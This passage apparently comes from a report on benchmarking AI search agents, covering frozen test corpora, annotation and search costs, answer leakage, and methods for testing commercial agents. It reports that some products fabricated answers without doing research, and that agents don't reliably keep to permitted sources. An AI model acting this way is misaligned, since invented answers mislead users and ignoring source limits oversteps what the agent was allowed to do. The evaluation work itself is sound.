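| Live search | Answers, with regular checks | Every search | The finished product | Answers leak, change or enter training data |
| Tracing failures | Evidence for each step | Same as the original run | A full log | Same as the original test |
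| Swapping modules | Same as the original test | Multiplied by the number of combinations | Replaceable parts | Same as the original test |

Annotation is the largest one-time effort in building a good frozen test. Checking the evidence for BrowseComp-Plus took about half an hour of human work for each question kept. CMASS uses language models for most of this work, and one of the researchers reviews the results. A second model rechecked about 23,000 judgments of whether a document was relevant and gave a different answer for 8.8% of them. The process kept only 80 of the 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. The ClimbMix index takes up 559 gigabytes, which is manageable for a university but too large for most laptops.

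Search fees matter much more for training than for testing. *OffSeeker* (2026) assumes a price of $1 per 1,000 searches and 15 searches per task, or 1.5 cents a question. *OpenResearcher* (2026), which describes the scaffold's training data, used 5.76 million searches to generate more than 97,000 runs. At the same price, those searches would have cost $5,760, and a commercial service's rate limits would have slowed the work. A local retriever avoided the search fees, although the machines that run it still cost money.

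In a test, the models usually cost more than the searches. *LongSearchEval* (2026) budgets up to $2,943 in model fees to collect and grade 1,600 long web-search runs, or about $1.84 each. Grading accounts for 38% of the total. The runs took 1,037 hours to collect, though running many at once can shorten the wait.

Every design with public questions eventually needs new ones, and some need corrections sooner. While moving questions to ClimbMix, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found some outdated answers and others that had always been wrong. They withhold their breakdown of each question into separate facts so that developers can't tune agents to the intermediate steps. Bosse and colleagues go further and don't publish their full set of tasks.

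### Testing an agent with a built-in search tool

An outside evaluator usually can't connect a commercial agent to a frozen corpus, so Bosse and colleagues ran 11 products by hand on the live web. They left out the quarter of their tasks that depend on blocking pages that contain the answer. When a product asked a clarifying question, they replied "You decide." They asked for the required format only after the research was finished, because some products invented an answer without doing any research when they received the task and the format instructions together.

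These results compare finished products, but an evaluator can still learn something about their parts. If a product allows search to be switched off, the evaluator can ask the same questions without it to see how much the product can answer from memory. Wang and colleagues could do this with Gemini and Step but not with Valyu. The evaluator can also attach a set of documents and ask for an answer based only on those, ideally with search off, because commercial agents don't reliably keep to a list of permitted sources.

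A list of the pages an agent visited is useful even without the agent's search queries. An evaluator can compare those pages with the questions to find leaked answers, then report the score with and without the affected questions. An evaluator who already knows which pages contain the evidence can also see which of them the agent opened, but not whether the others appeared in its search results.

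Testing the company's model through its API with a frozen search tool gives more control, but the result applies to the model, not the product. A large gap between the model's and the product's results would still be a reason to examine the product's scaffold and search engine more closely.

Live scores also need a reference point, because the web may change between two tests of the same commercial agent. An evaluator can run an open agent with a fixed model and scaffold on the same questions and the same days. If both agents' scores fall by a similar amount six months later, it is probably because the web or its search engines changed. If only the commercial agent's score falls, the company has probably changed the product or its search tool.
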